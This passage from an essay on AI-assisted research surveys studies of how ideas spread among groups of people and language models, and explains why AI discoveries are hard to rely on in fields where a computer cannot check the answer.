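Experiments with groups of language models have produced results much like those with people. Eleni Nisioti and colleagues (2024) had groups of models play a game of combining elements to discover new ones. Groups whose contacts changed over time did better than groups in which every model always had access to all the others' discoveries. Limiting contact evidently preserves some variety even when all the players are copies of the same model.

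Adding people to networks of AI models may do more to keep ideas varied. Shota Shiiku and colleagues (2025) passed stories through networks of people, AI models, or both, where each member chose a story and rewrote it. The AI networks had the most varied stories at first, but after repeated rounds the mixed networks' stories were more varied. People and models seem to change stories in different ways, so each keeps the other's stories from becoming too similar.

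But people don't always retain what a machine finds. Levin Brinkmann and colleagues (2022) placed an algorithm in chains of people who learned a planning task from one another. The algorithm found good solutions that people tended to miss, and the next person in the chain did better. The gain soon faded because later people returned to the strategies that came naturally to them. This is a small-scale version of Henrich's Tasmanian problem. Human colleagues could also fail to retain an AI's discovery, which is a real possibility for proofs that nobody finds readable.

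Go players have done better. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined millions of moves by professionals and found that they began to play better and more novel moves after superhuman Go programs appeared. The players had years to study the programs' games and strong reasons to do so.

### When no computer can check the answer

Nearly all of these successes come from fields where results are easy to check. A model that is wrong nine times out of ten is still very useful if a computer can reject the failures. Lean could fully check 42 percent of the October results. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired fourteen others.

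Suppose instead that the 4,000 problems had been biology questions, each with one suggested answer that took a month of laboratory work to test. If 372 answers were right, as in mathematics, testing all 4,000 would take 333 years of work, or nearly eleven months for each success. The co-scientist needed only two days because Penadés's team had already done the experiments. The co-scientist had also proposed four other explanations, and without the team's results nobody could have known which of the five to believe.

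Judgments of an idea made before it is tested can also be badly wrong. In a follow-up to their study of research ideas, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, some from people and some from a model. Once reviewers saw the finished projects, the scores of the model's ideas fell much further than those of the people's ideas, and their earlier lead disappeared. Ideas that sounded novel had often left out what was needed to make them work.

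Newer models still have trouble with research that lacks a built-in check. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and no model met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and preferred their own output to better human work. The sofic proof also succeeded by reusing existing ideas, but a proof checker could confirm that the combination worked. Most research has no comparable way to correct a model that relies on its first attempt.
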